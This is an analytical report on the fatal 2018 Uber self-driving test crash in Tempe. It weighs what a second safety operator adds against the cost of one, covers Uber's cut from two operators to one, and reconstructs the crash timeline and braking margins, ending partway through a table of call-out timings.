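# One or Two People in a Self-Driving Test Car: What the Second Operator Contributes

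## What a crew does in a self-driving test car

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. One Uber employee was in the car, in the driver's seat. Uber's rules had required two employees until about five months earlier.

Companies that develop self-driving cars test them on public roads with employees on board, who watch the software and take over when it fails. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes in detail how Uber organized this work.

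### The car and the test operator

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drives the car. Uber's ADS detected its surroundings with a laser scanner on the roof, eight radars and eleven cameras. It classified objects as vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists or unknown, predicted where each would go next, and steered, accelerated and braked accordingly. It worked only on routes that Uber had mapped. In Tempe, these were urban and rural roads but not highways, and the ADS could drive them at up to 45 mph, day or night, in most weather short of heavy rain or snow. On these routes it did all of the driving, including lane changes, turns and stops at traffic lights.

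Developers expect an automated driving system (ADS) to make mistakes during testing. The NTSB observed that this is true of any product in development, but part of an ADS's development happens on public roads, so its developers have to anticipate failures and provide safeguards against them. Safety engineers use the term "safety redundancy" for an extra layer of protection that can catch a failure the other layers miss. Automatic emergency braking is one such layer. A person in the driver's seat is another, and Uber treated that person as its main safeguard in an emergency.

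Uber's test operators started the ADS by pulling up a red knob on the center console and pressing a silver button behind it. They then had to watch the road and how the ADS responded to it. Uber wanted them to keep their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot just above the brake pedal, partly so they could react quickly and partly because it thought the posture would keep them vigilant. Steering, braking, accelerating or pushing the red knob back down switched the ADS off at once. The moment when control passes from the software to the person is called the takeover.

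Deciding when to take over is harder than taking over. The ADS sounded an alert before it reached the edge of its mapped area, but a sensor fault could shut it down without warning, and a misjudgment by the software might trigger no alert until very late. In an emergency, Uber expected its operators to step in only if a collision was imminent, not merely because the software had mislabeled an object. The operator therefore had to tell a harmless mistake from a dangerous one within a second or two, while the car was still driving itself. Operators typically cannot predict when they will need to act, which *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) gives as a reason to monitor them electronically.

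Uber trained operators for at least three weeks. On a closed course, they faced motorized dummies standing in for pedestrians, including jaywalkers, and they had to pass a written test and a driving test. Most of the job was uneventful. Two former operators told CityLab, a news outlet that covers cities, that shifts lasted eight to ten hours, often spent repeating the same loop, with one scheduled 30-minute lunch break. Uber replied that operators could take 10- to 15-minute rests whenever they needed them. The loop on which Herzberg died was 11.2 miles long, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

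One of the two former operators, Ryan Kelley, worked in Pittsburgh. The other worked in Tempe and spoke anonymously. Uber had fired both, Kelley for rolling through a stop sign (he disputes this) and the other man for using a phone while the car was moving. Their criticism of the company therefore calls for some caution, although the second man's phone use arguably makes him a good witness on the temptations operators face.

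### Tagging

Tagging means marking and describing events during a drive for engineers to review later. Uber's cars recorded video continuously, and its engineers reviewed segments of it as they developed the software. With a tag, they knew which segment to open and what a person in the car thought had happened. Three kinds of events called for a tag: something notable outside, such as a stopped school bus; odd behavior by the ADS, such as a wrong reaction to a situation it should have handled; and trouble with the onboard equipment.

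Until the autumn of 2017, the second operator tagged events. This employee, whom Uber called the event tagger, sat in the front passenger seat with a laptop, followed the car's path on it and typed in notes. Uber then mounted a tablet beside the steering wheel and added tagging to the test operator's duties. While the car was moving, the tablet accepted only tags that took one or two touches. After a takeover, it displayed two icons for ten seconds, one for a potentially hazardous event and one for behavior by the automated driving system that was only unusual. The operator was to press one if possible and report the details after pulling over or finishing the route.

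### Automation complacency

Automation complacency is poor monitoring of an automated system by a person who has seen it work well most of the time. Researchers have found it in simulated industrial plants, air traffic control and aviation accidents, and the NTSB found it in the grounding of a passenger ship. It usually happens to people in this kind of job and is not a character flaw. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB faulted Uber for not recognizing the risk and not developing effective countermeasures.

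Staying alert gets harder as the software improves. J. Christian Gerdes, a Stanford engineering professor who has tested automated vehicles since the 1990s, gave CityLab the example of an early form of adaptive cruise control that could detect only moving objects. Drivers stayed alert because they had to look out for every stopped vehicle ahead, and Gerdes thought this limitation made the system safer in some ways. In one week of March 2017, Uber's test cars averaged 0.67 miles between human interventions on one Tempe loop, or one every couple of minutes at city speeds, according to company figures that CityLab passed on. The anonymous operator recalled later going an hour or two without taking over and thinking, "maybe I could take my eyes off the road." A weekly average and one man's memory don't establish a trend, but they are consistent with research showing that people detect failures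 less well when failures are rare.

Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher, has called this the automation conundrum. *Buzz Buzz* (2026), a paper on vibration cues for drivers, quotes her as saying that the more reliable the automation becomes, the less likely the people overseeing it are to know what they need to know and to be able to take over. An occasional failure may not keep them alert for long. In *How Can I Trust You?*, a driving experiment with twenty participants, trust in the automation dropped after a first failure, but it was already rising again ten seconds after a second failure had ended, though trust is only a rough guide to attention.

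The UK Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a National Centre for Social Research review of 59 studies, covers "Level 2" cars, which steer and control their own speed while the driver must supervise throughout. Drivers in these cars generally paid less attention, monitored less and were less vigilant than people driving manually. In one simulator study, as the drive went on, they got worse at telling safely stopped vehicles from hazardous ones and raised more false alarms, while manual drivers raised fewer. Trust grew with experience, and a period of error-free running tended to restore it after an error had reduced it.

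Findings on drivers' attention vary. A study of Tesla owners found that they kept their eyes on the road 89 percent of the time with the automation on, and several on-road studies found drivers about as engaged as in manual driving. The drivers in those on-road studies were new to the system, and novelty may have kept them interested, which would fit with complacency developing over time. The loss of vigilance is also better established than the usual explanation for it. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) attributes the loss to underload, meaning that a person who moves from driving to watching has too little to do. Yet most of the workload studies in the Department for Transport review found little or no difference between manual and automated driving, and *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*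 (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) also describes the earlier literature as mixed.

It is unclear how well findings about private motorists apply to test operators. Operators are trained employees who know that the software is unfinished, which ought to help, but they also drive the same loop for eight hours, which private motorists do not. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a Macquarie University study in which people using automation overestimated their awareness and readiness to respond, but recognized hazards more slowly than people who were driving manually. If a test operator misjudges his own alertness in the same way, a colleague who can see him would be of some use.

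### What a second operator might contribute

A second operator might take over the tagging, provide a second pair of eyes on the road, check the partner's conduct, and keep the partner alert by being company. Later sections test each of these. Uber claimed only the first. Its spokeswoman told CityLab after the crash that the person in the passenger seat had been there strictly to take notes and had never been responsible for the car's safety. Both former operators disagreed. The NTSB also disagreed in part, describing the second operator as a way to detect hazards and to remind the test operator of his or her duties. The two positions are partly compatible, since a person can make a car safer even if that isn't part of the job.

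A second operator can take over tagging. One of the former operators remembered cars braking for steam that rose from a hole in the road, which an engineer would want to know about. With two people in the car, the tagger types the note while the test operator keeps looking ahead. A lone operator has to look at the tablet, and at 45 mph a two-second glance covers about 130 feet. Tags were quick and infrequent on Uber's tablet, so the total time lost was probably small, but the unusual events that call for a tag may also be poor moments to look away. In November 2019 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, a group of carmakers that includes Toyota, GM and Ford, published *Best Practice for in-vehicle fallback test driver (safety operator) selection*. Autonomous Vehicle International reported that under these guidelines the test driver's sole responsibility is the safe operation of the vehicle.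 Taken literally, that leaves tagging to somebody else, or to software.

The case for a second pair of eyes rests on Kelley's account that taggers, when they were not typing, watched the sidewalks for anybody who might dart into traffic. Suppose the test operator is checking a mirror as the car changes lanes, and a man on the right steps toward the curb. The partner sees him and says "pedestrian, right." Such a call-out, a short spoken warning in words that the crew has agreed on, can help only if there is time for the partner to notice and speak and for the test operator to look up, understand and brake. It does little for a hazard that appears one second ahead but may help a lot with one that is visible for four or five. The partner also can't watch the sidewalk while typing on a laptop, so the more tagging they take off the test operator, the less they can look for hazards. Gerdes always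 puts a second person in the car when he tests, although he tests only on closed tracks.

A partner in the next seat can see the driver pick up a phone and object immediately. Uber banned phone use at the wheel and could fire operators for it. It relied on operators to report themselves and each other, and on managers to review video from a camera facing the driver. The NTSB found that managers seldom reviewed the video, and usually did so only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule; it retrained nine and fired nine. Uber used both two-person and one-person crews during that period, so the count doesn't show which arrangement better prevented phone use.

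A second operator matters most late in a shift. Kelley recalled nights when, after some hours, he felt his attention fading and did not entirely trust himself in the car. When he was alone he could listen to music or sit in silence, but a partner could talk to him and might notice if he stopped answering. This is likely to matter more at night. In a Swedish motorway study in the Department for Transport review, driver assistance made people sleepier at night but had little or no such effect during the day. The study did not test whether a passenger would have kept them awake.

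### What a second operator costs

Adding a second operator means paying two people instead of one for every test mile. With a fixed staff, it also halves the number of cars that can be out at once, so eighty operators can crew eighty cars alone or forty in pairs. Uber had 40 test cars and 254 operators in Tempe at the time of the crash, and one reason it gave for moving to a single operator was a larger number of test vehicles. Developers want test miles because they expose faults, so a company that keeps two people in each car also learns somewhat more slowly unless it hires more staff.

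Conversation can keep a crew alert, but it can also distract them. One Chinese survey in the Department for Transport review counted talking to passengers among the non-driving activities that people expect to take up while the car drives itself, along with reading, watching videos and using a phone. Unlike using a phone, talking leaves the eyes free for the road. Still, a crew absorbed in conversation may be wide awake and fail to notice that the software is about to run a red light.

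Finally, each person may rely on the other to watch the road. The test operator might look at the tablet for longer because they assume the partner is watching, and the partner might type a longer note because watching is the test operator's job. Psychologists call this loss of effort under shared responsibility social loafing. Complacency adds to it here, because both people have seen the same hours of competent driving. If both have concluded that the car can cope, the partner may be looking at a laptop or out of the side window when the test operator looks down.

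## Uber's cut from two operators to one, 2017

Uber put two employees in every car when it began testing in Pittsburgh in 2016. In the autumn of 2017 it merged their jobs into one and sent many of its operators out alone. The company explained the change several times over the next two years, first to investors and reporters and later to accident investigators, and its explanations partly conflict.

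### The two-person crew

Uber organized its test drives somewhat like flights. Operators called the driver's seat the left seat, their supervisors were "flight managers", and the ten shift teams in Tempe had names from Alpha to Juliet. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman’s Factual Report*, a background document from the crash investigation, uses "pilot" for the person behind the wheel and "co-pilot" for the person in the passenger seat.

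The pilot watched everything the car did and took control for any reason, such as when it ran a red light or strayed from its route. The co-pilot identified abnormal driving by the car, called out road signs, helped navigate, and communicated with the operations center. The NTSB's final report described only the co-pilot's laptop work.

A co-pilot who calls out road signs has to look through the windshield and talk to the driver, while one who only annotates can look at a screen most of the time and doesn't have to speak. If the co-pilot reads out "speed limit 25" at the start of a work zone and the car is doing 35, the driver learns that the car is going too fast without having to search for the sign. The list of four duties probably reflects Uber's own understanding of the job, because the company's head of system safety belonged to the NTSB group that investigated its operations. The four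 duties did not include looking out for pedestrians or telling the driver when to brake.

Unnamed current and former employees gave a slightly different description in Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars*. They said the second operator logged the car's problems on an iPad app and responded to the car's prompts to identify objects on the road. The equipment may have varied, since Uber tested first with Ford Fusion sedans and later with Volvo SUVs.

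Uber's three-week course prepared operators for both seats. It began with three days in a classroom on company policy and two days of driving a test car manually. It ended on public roads with a mentor, who decided whether the operators were ready. The operator in the Tempe crash finished this course in late July 2017 and started as an event tagger. Uber switched her to working alone on October 25.

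For most of this period the cars also carried paying customers, and Uber expected its operators to act as ambassadors for the technology. A co-pilot could presumably answer riders' questions while the driver watched the road.

### Merging the two jobs

The NTSB dates the change to September and October 2017. Other accounts put it in October, around November, or toward the end of the year. The dates are compatible if Uber made the change gradually, and the company later described going from two operators to one "in some vehicles".

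The tablet came before the cut to one operator. It covered the Volvo's original infotainment screen and, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, showed a navigation view while the car was moving. Tapping an icon to tag an event took less effort than typing a note, but it recorded less. A tagger could write that the car had braked for steam, while a tap recorded only that the car had done something odd, and the explanation had to come later from the operator's memory or the recordings.

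When Uber moved to one operator per car, it also merged two groups of test drivers in the Phoenix area. Jalopnik's *Uber's Autonomous Test Cars Lagged Behind Competitors Before The Arizona Crash*, a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that one group took the cars into difficult situations that would have ended in a crash without intervention. The other carried customers and took over early to spare them small annoyances such as hard braking. Uber made both changes as it prepared for a service with no driver. In November it stopped carrying passengers to concentrate on development, according to the NTSB, although CityLab reported in March 2018 that some cars still carried them.

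### Uber's reasons

Uber told the NTSB that merging the two roles was an operational decision that let it increase the number of test cars, and that the tablet had made tagging simple enough for one person to both monitor and tag. The fleet's total mileage rose quickly, from one million miles in September 2017 to two million by December, according to company documents that the New York Times obtained. But the cut doesn't explain all of the increase, because Uber was also hiring quickly in Arizona.

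Eric Meyhofer, who led Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, gave a different reason at an investors' conference in Detroit in January 2018. According to Claims Journal's *Uber Nearing Self-Driving Cars Without Human Backup Driver*, he said the cars had improved enough for Uber to remove one of the two people. The remaining driver entered data on a screen "in rare cases". Better software makes fewer mistakes, which reduces the need for a second person to record them.

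The software had improved, but the available figures don't suggest that takeovers were rare. According to Jalopnik, Uber's cars were still falling short of a target of 13 miles per intervention in March 2018. At an average of 25 mph, a car that met the target would need a takeover about every half hour. The target was far higher than the 0.67 miles per intervention on one Tempe loop a year earlier, though the two figures may not cover the same roads. Uber told CityLab that miles per intervention did not measure the overall safety of its testing, which is reasonable, because a cautious operator takes over more often than a careless one. But the figure is a fairly good measure of how often operators had something to tag.

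As the software improves, the tagger has less to type, but the driver finds it harder to stay alert. The second operator therefore becomes less useful for clerical work and more useful for keeping the driver alert. Meyhofer's argument covered only the clerical work.

An unnamed source gave Quartz another reason in 2018, saying that one operator was a natural step between two and none. The article appeared in Route Fifty as *Uber Has Terminated Its Self-driving Car Operators In Pittsburgh*. The source said Uber had also admitted to cutting costs. An Uber spokeswoman similarly told CityLab that the reduction was a carefully considered step toward higher levels of autonomy.

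This argument works for data collection. Nobody can take notes in an empty car, so a company that wants to run empty cars must learn to get what it needs from recordings, and it can practice this while a driver is still on board. The argument is weaker for safety. A car with one operator still relies on a human to catch the software's mistakes, and has one fewer person to do it. Testing with one operator reveals little about whether the software can drive safely without a human, unless the company also studies what would have happened if the operator had not taken over.

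The spokeswoman defined the second person's job as annotating each intervention with what was happening around the car. She added that, after testing, Uber felt it could do this from the logs once the car had returned to base. The testing therefore seems to have been about whether the notes would be good enough. She did not claim that Uber had compared how well one-person and two-person crews watched the road.

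Her statement that the passenger-seat operator had never had a safety role also depends on this narrow definition. It may well be accurate about formal responsibility, since Uber's rules made the person behind the wheel responsible for the car. But the passenger-seat operator's duties included spotting abnormal driving and calling out signs, both of which can prevent accidents.

### Did the lone operator still tag while driving?

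Uber's explanations conflict most over how much data the driver had to enter during a drive. Meyhofer described a driver who occasionally entered data. Two months later, the spokeswoman said that Uber could annotate interventions from logs after the drive, which implies that the driver had little or nothing to enter. Yet Uber told the NTSB that one person could now both monitor and tag, and the NTSB found that Uber instructed drivers to tag an event as soon as possible afterward, if driving conditions were safe.

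CityLab's *Self-Driving Uber Investigation Reveals Handoff Problem* (2018) reports that former operators remembered a stricter rule, under which operators working alone were not supposed to touch the screen without first stopping the car. Ryan Kelley, the former Pittsburgh operator, said this was sometimes hard to obey. He liked to look at the display to check whether the car had seen what he had seen and was going to stop.

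These accounts may be compatible. Uber could have allowed quick taps while the car was moving, required operators to stop the car for longer entries, and filled in the rest from recordings. In that case, the spokeswoman's account left out the taps. The rule may also have differed between Pittsburgh and Tempe, or changed during the winter.

The amount of attention the taps took is harder to judge. A software engineer, whom Business Insider did not name, said that doing both jobs was "like watching their cellphone 10 to 15% of the time", which would be six to nine minutes an hour. Takeover tags alone can't account for that. Even ten takeovers an hour would add up to less than two minutes if the operator looked at the tablet for the full ten seconds that the icons stayed up each time. The engineer may have been exaggerating, or may also have been counting other tags, requests to identify objects,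 and the looking without touching that Kelley described.

The tablet's log from the Tempe crash trip shows one tag in the last 20 minutes. The ADS alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she took manual control three seconds later, tagged the event and switched the ADS back on within about ten seconds. She didn't touch the tablet again. One trip is weak evidence, especially since the NTSB found that this operator was distracted, so she may have missed events she should have tagged.

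The timing of that tag matters more than the number of taps. The tablet displayed the prompt for a takeover tag just when a separate tagger was most useful, because the ADS was off, the person was driving, and whatever had caused the takeover might still be on the road ahead.

### The objections

Some people inside Uber objected to the cut, although most of the evidence for this is anonymous. Morris (2018), in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash*, and Jalopnik both reported that Uber went ahead despite some employees' safety concerns. Both were relaying the New York Times, so they count as one account, based on unnamed people and internal documents.

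Business Insider reported that a safety driver, whom it did not name, had emailed Meyhofer with concerns after the change. A former engineer, also unnamed, said the drivers felt that Uber was asking them to drive in circles and that their feedback changed nothing. That complaint is more about morale than safety, but a bored operator who thinks nobody reads the tags is unlikely to be careful.

The best-documented objection came from Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving operation, who emailed its leaders days before the fatal crash. According to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018), he complained that safety drivers were behaving poorly and that some appeared to lack proper training or vetting, and he proposed putting a co-driver back in each car. The Information, a technology news outlet, had published details of the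 email.

He also wrote that accidents were happening nearly every other day, but the NTSB counted 37 crashes and incidents in the 18 months before Herzberg's death, or about two a month. The NTSB counted only cars in autonomous mode, so Miller may have included manual driving and minor scrapes. In 33 of the 37, another vehicle had hit the test car, and a second operator could have done little to prevent that. Miller's worry about drivers' conduct is more relevant here and has some support. The New York Times reported, again from unnamed sources, that Uber had fired one driver after a colleague saw them asleep at the wheel, and that another had been air drumming as the car went through an intersection.

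Uber relied partly on operators' colleagues to report violations, and once most operators worked alone, the colleague best placed to see a violation was no longer in the car. The NTSB later concluded that removing the second operator had made Uber's poor oversight worse, according to Heavy Duty Trucking.

Most of the former operators who objected to the cut had worked both in pairs and alone. Kelley told CityLab that the technology was improving but "the car still wasn't ready for that second set of eyes to be removed." He and the anonymous Tempe operator called the cut premature and said the co-pilot contributed to safety indirectly. Ian Bennett, who worked for Uber in Pittsburgh from 2016 to 2017, told CityLab that it was easy to become complacent without a second person, particularly when the car had done nothing alarming for months. All three spoke after the crash, when it was easy to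 see the decision as a mistake.

The operator in the Tempe crash told the NTSB that the cut had coincided with the change of chief executive and "seemed to be more a policy decision than an advancement in the technology" (quoted in Hawkins, 2019, *Serious safety lapses led to Uber's fatal self-driving crash, new documents suggest*). Uber replied that it had made the decision before Dara Khosrowshahi became chief executive. Both could be right about the timing, since Uber could have made the decision under one chief executive and carried it out under the next. The operator had an interest in shifting responsibility to Uber, because prosecutors were considering charges against her. Still, her view is close to Uber's own statement to the NTSB that the change was an operational decision.

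Uber's organization makes this more plausible. The Advanced Technologies Group had a team for the safety of the technology but no separate division for the safety of its test operations, and the head of operations also did the work of a safety manager. The department that wanted more cars on the road was therefore responsible for weighing the risk of removing one of the two operators. This arrangement made the risk easier to overlook, though it doesn't prove that the risk went unexamined.

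### What the second seat cost

Richard Wallace of the Center for Automotive Research in Michigan said after the crash that one person was "clearly cheaper" than two. According to the Taipei Times (2018), he also said that companies commonly used two or even three operators for more demanding tests, and most of Uber's competitors had at least two people in the car.

This example is illustrative. Meyhofer put the fleet's mileage at 80,000 miles a week, and Quartz reported that Uber paid its Pittsburgh operators $24 an hour. The average speed of 25 mph is an assumption. On the night of the Tempe crash, the car passed the same stretch of its 11.2-mile loop twice, about 23.5 minutes apart, which works out to nearly 29 mph. But that was late in the evening, so 25 mph seems reasonable for a whole day's driving.

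At 25 mph, 80,000 miles takes 3,200 hours of driving. A second operator for all of those hours costs 3,200 × $24 = $76,800 a week, or about $4 million a year. The result depends on the speed:

| Assumed average speed | Driving hours per week | Second seat, per week | Second seat, per year | Second seat, per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 4,000 | $96,000 | $5.0 million | $1.20 |
| 25 mph | 3,200 | $76,800 | $4.0 million | $0.96 |
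| 30 mph | 2,667 | $64,000 | $3.3 million | $0.80 |

With two people in each car, 3,200 hours of driving a week requires 6,400 hours of work, or 160 operators who each spend 40 hours on the road. In pairs, they can keep 80 cars running for 40 hours a week. Alone, they can run 160 cars and cover 160,000 miles for the same wages. If Uber had wanted only the original 80,000 miles, it could have managed with 80 operators.

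The cost was almost certainly higher than $4 million, because Uber paid its operators for many hours when they were not driving. CityLab counted about 400 operators in early 2018. If each worked 40 hours a week, Uber was paying for 16,000 hours a week to get roughly 3,200 on the road. Similarly, the operator in the Tempe crash had driven test cars for a total of 234 hours after nearly eight months of full-time work since her training, though some of her time as a tagger in the passenger seat may not have counted. Briefings, breaks and vehicle checks took up some of the hours not spent driving.

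Putting a second operator in every car would have required about 400 more people if they had as much idle time as the existing staff. At $24 an hour, they would have cost about $20 million a year before benefits. Existing staff could presumably have covered some of this work during their idle hours, so the actual cost would probably have been between $4 million and $20 million a year. The $24 Pittsburgh wage may also be too high for Arizona, where a staffing agency was advertising for Waymo operators at $20 an hour.

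Meyhofer's unit had 1,600 people working on self-driving cars in January 2018. Even at $24 an hour each, their wages would have come to about $80 million a year, and engineers earn much more than $24 an hour. The second operators would therefore have cost at most 5 percent of the unit's payroll on the low estimate and at most 25 percent on the high one.

The number of operators may not have limited the mileage anyway. At the time of the crash, Tempe's 254 operators, each working 40 hours a week, could in theory have crewed all 40 of its cars in pairs for 127 hours a week, or about 18 hours a day. Breaks, absences and repairs would have reduced that considerably, but by then Tempe seems to have been shorter of cars than of operators. In that situation, removing the second operator saves wages but adds few miles.

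## The Tempe crash and what a second person could have changed

The operator of the car that struck Elaine Herzberg had a phone beside her streaming a television show for the whole 39-minute trip. A second operator could have noticed the phone at any point, but would have had about three seconds to spot Herzberg, shout and get a response.

### The last ten seconds

At 9:58 p.m. on Sunday, March 18, 2018, the car was on its second lap of the test loop, driving north in the right lane of N. Mill Avenue. The road was dry and lit by streetlights. Herzberg was crossing from the median on the car's left, away from any crosswalk. She wore a dark coat, and her bicycle had no side reflectors.

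The times below come from the NTSB's final report. The operator's glances come from video and are accurate only to about a second.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Automated driving system (ADS) | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 35 mph | Starts to accelerate because the speed limit rises | |
| About 6 | 44 mph | | Looks down toward the bottom of the center console |
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detects Herzberg, about 350 feet ahead; classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
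| 5.2 | 45 mph | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Car leaves a long curve, 243 feet from the point of impact; Herzberg has just entered the lane to its left | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Reclassifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Places her partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
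| 1.2 | 43 mph | Recognizes an emergency and withholds braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | Switches off because the operator has steered | Steers left |
| 0 | 39 mph | Impact | |
| 0.7 after | 37 mph | | Brakes |

The ADS discarded its record of an object's past positions each time it reclassified the object, so it never detected that Herzberg was walking across the road. Uber also hadn't programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. By the time it recognized the emergency, avoiding her would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed it to use. In such cases it held off braking for one second, so that a false alarm would not cause a violent stop, and it did not alert the operator when that second began. Until the last fifth of a second before impact,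 someone in the car had to notice Herzberg without help from the software.

### The operator's attention

About 15 minutes before the drive, while the car was still in Uber's garage, the operator took a phone out of a backpack and put it at the bottom of the center console, below the tablet and out of view of the camera that faced her. Records from the streaming service show that her account played a television show continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m.

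The car spent almost 39 minutes on public roads and was moving for 31.5 of them. The operator spent 34 percent of that moving time, or nearly 11 minutes, looking down toward the bottom of the console. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at 45 mph to travel a third of a mile. It came about 23.5 minutes before the crash, on the same section of N. Mill Avenue.

In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, or about once every eight seconds. Seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9 seconds. The five-second glance before the crash was therefore normal for this trip. If a hazard had appeared at a random moment, there was about a one in three chance that she would have been looking down.

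She gave investigators a different account, saying her personal phone was in her purse, her company phone was on the passenger seat, and she had been attending to the tablet just before the crash.

### Tagging

Her account is inconsistent with the tablet's log. She entered her last tag about 19 minutes before the crash, and according to the NTSB's report on the car's automation, the tablet then displayed nothing that needed a response. Logging events therefore did not cause her distraction when Herzberg crossed. A second person assigned to tag events would also have had nothing to type at that moment.

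In *Death By Uber 4*, a critique of the investigation, Green relays another explanation from the operator, that she was using the messaging app Slack to communicate with Uber's base as part of her job. If so, Uber's decision to merge the two roles in 2017 would matter more, because talking to the base had been the co-pilot's job. The evidence better supports the explanation that she was watching the television show, because she was looking toward the place where she had put her personal phone, and by her own account the company phone was on the passenger seat. A streaming record shows that the show was playing, but not that she was watching it at every moment.

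Merging the roles may also have contributed indirectly. An operator who has to use a tablet gets used to looking down and to the right, and the operator's phone was just below the tablet. A supervisor skimming the video could easily mistake a glance at the phone for a glance at the tablet. The NTSB did not investigate this possibility, which would explain why the habit was easy to hide, but not why the operator watched a show at work.

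### Would a partner have tolerated the phone?

The phone was between the two front seats, so a partner could hardly have missed it. Even a partner who did miss it might have noticed how often the operator looked down. One objection at any point in 39 minutes would have stopped this behavior if the operator had listened, so the partner would not have needed fast reactions.

A second person's presence alone might have kept the operator off her phone. She set it up before she left the garage, when she knew she would be alone, and many people who would do that in private would not do it beside a colleague who could report them. This is probably the most plausible way a second operator would have prevented the crash, although nobody can test it.

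A second operator might not have stopped the driver from watching the show. Colleagues tolerate a lot from each other, and the partner might have been watching too. The phone rule was also mainly about the driver. The NTSB's operations report describes posters near the drivers' lounge in Tempe that banned phone use "in the left seat", and the anonymous former operator gave CityLab the rule in nearly the same words. A partner using their own phone in the right seat would have been in a weak position to complain.

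Uber's disciplinary rules may also have discouraged reports. They classed any physical use of a phone while operating a test vehicle as a critical infraction, which meant dismissal. An employee who reported a partner could expect that partner to be fired. Asking the partner to put the phone away had no such consequence, so an employee who would never have reported a partner might still have corrected them in the car.

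Uber's figures don't settle the question. Despite the written penalty, the company fired only nine of the 18 operators it caught breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber used both one- and two-person crews during those eleven months, and neither it nor the NTSB published a breakdown by crew size. An Uber spokeswoman told CityLab that the company had fired roughly a dozen operators for phone use, perhaps because she was counting a longer period.

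Even a breakdown of violations by crew size would be hard to interpret. Uber usually reviewed video after someone reported a possible violation, and a partner is the person most likely to report one. Pairs could therefore have had more recorded violations than lone operators even if they used their phones less. A fair comparison would need a random sample of video from both kinds of crew and the hours each kind drove. Uber had the cameras to do this, but it could not document how often it made spot-checks.

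The operator's own record is similarly uninformative. No colleague ever reported her, and Uber gave her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. Investigators found no evidence that anybody at Uber had watched her videos before the crash. She had worked alone since October 25, so for most of that quarter and until the crash, her colleagues seldom had a chance to see how she behaved at the wheel. She had spent the previous three months in two-person crews, but she may have behaved well in company, or her partners may not have reported what they saw.

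### How late the car could still have stopped

A partner who failed to stop the phone use could still have acted as a lookout. How much that would have helped depends on how late the operator could have braked and still avoided Herzberg.

The Tempe police determined that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that stretch of road, or lose about 29.6 feet per second of speed every second. From 44 mph, or 64.5 feet per second, it would need a little over two seconds to stop.

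The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped before reaching Herzberg by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve, or about 2.0 seconds before impact. This limit is cautious because it allows roughly as much time as the car needs to stop. A car that slows at a constant rate averages half its starting speed while braking, so it needs to start braking only half that long before impact.

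With starting speed v and deceleration a, the latest moment to brake is v/2a before impact:

64.5 ÷ (2 × 29.6) ≈ 1.1 seconds

At that moment the car is about 70 feet from Herzberg, which is its stopping distance. If full braking starts t seconds before impact and t is less than 1.1, the car hits her at a speed of √(v² − 2avt).

| Full braking starts | Distance left | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 seconds before impact | 129 feet | Stops nearly 60 feet short |
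| 1.1 seconds | 71 feet | Stops just short |
| 1.0 second | 65 feet | Hits at about 13 mph |
| 0.75 second | 48 feet | Hits at about 25 mph |
| 0.5 second | 32 feet | Hits at about 32 mph |

These figures assume that the car would otherwise have held 44 mph. It had already begun to slow for a right turn at the next intersection, which is why it hit Herzberg at 39 mph without anybody braking. The figures also assume that the brakes reach full force at once and that the operator presses hard enough, and neither is likely. The real deadline was probably between 1.1 and 2.0 seconds before impact.

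Even braking too late to stop the car would have given Herzberg more time to get out of its way. If full braking had started 1.0 second before impact, the car would have reached her about half a second later. At a brisk walk of 5 feet per second, she would have moved nearly 3 feet farther to the right. The car struck her slightly to the passenger side of its center, so 3 feet might have taken her most or all of the way past it. Braking that started 0.5 second before impact would have delayed the car by less than a tenth of a second, and she would have been in almost the same place.

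Volvo's simulations support this. The SUV came with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's ADS was on. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with these systems active and no driver response. The brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before impact. The car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, because braking delayed it long enough for her to walk clear, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and had an interest in the result. But when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, staged the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

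### Time for a call-out

A partner couldn't press the brake pedal. The red knob on the center console was within the partner's reach, but it only returned control to the operator behind the wheel. To stop the car, the partner had to call out and the operator had to respond.

The NTSB assumed that an attentive driver would have noticed Herzberg when the car left the curve, 3.9 seconds before impact. If a partner had begun to notice her then, the pair would have had 3.9 − 1.1 = 2.8 seconds to complete the whole sequence under the idealized limit, or 1.9 seconds under the cautious one. An attentive operator working alone would have had the same time but fewer steps.

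No investigator timed a spoken warning, so the durations in this table are assumptions. The results use the idealized limit.

| | Quick crew | Average crew | Slow crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner notices and recognizes the danger | 0.5 s | 1.0 s | 1.5 s |
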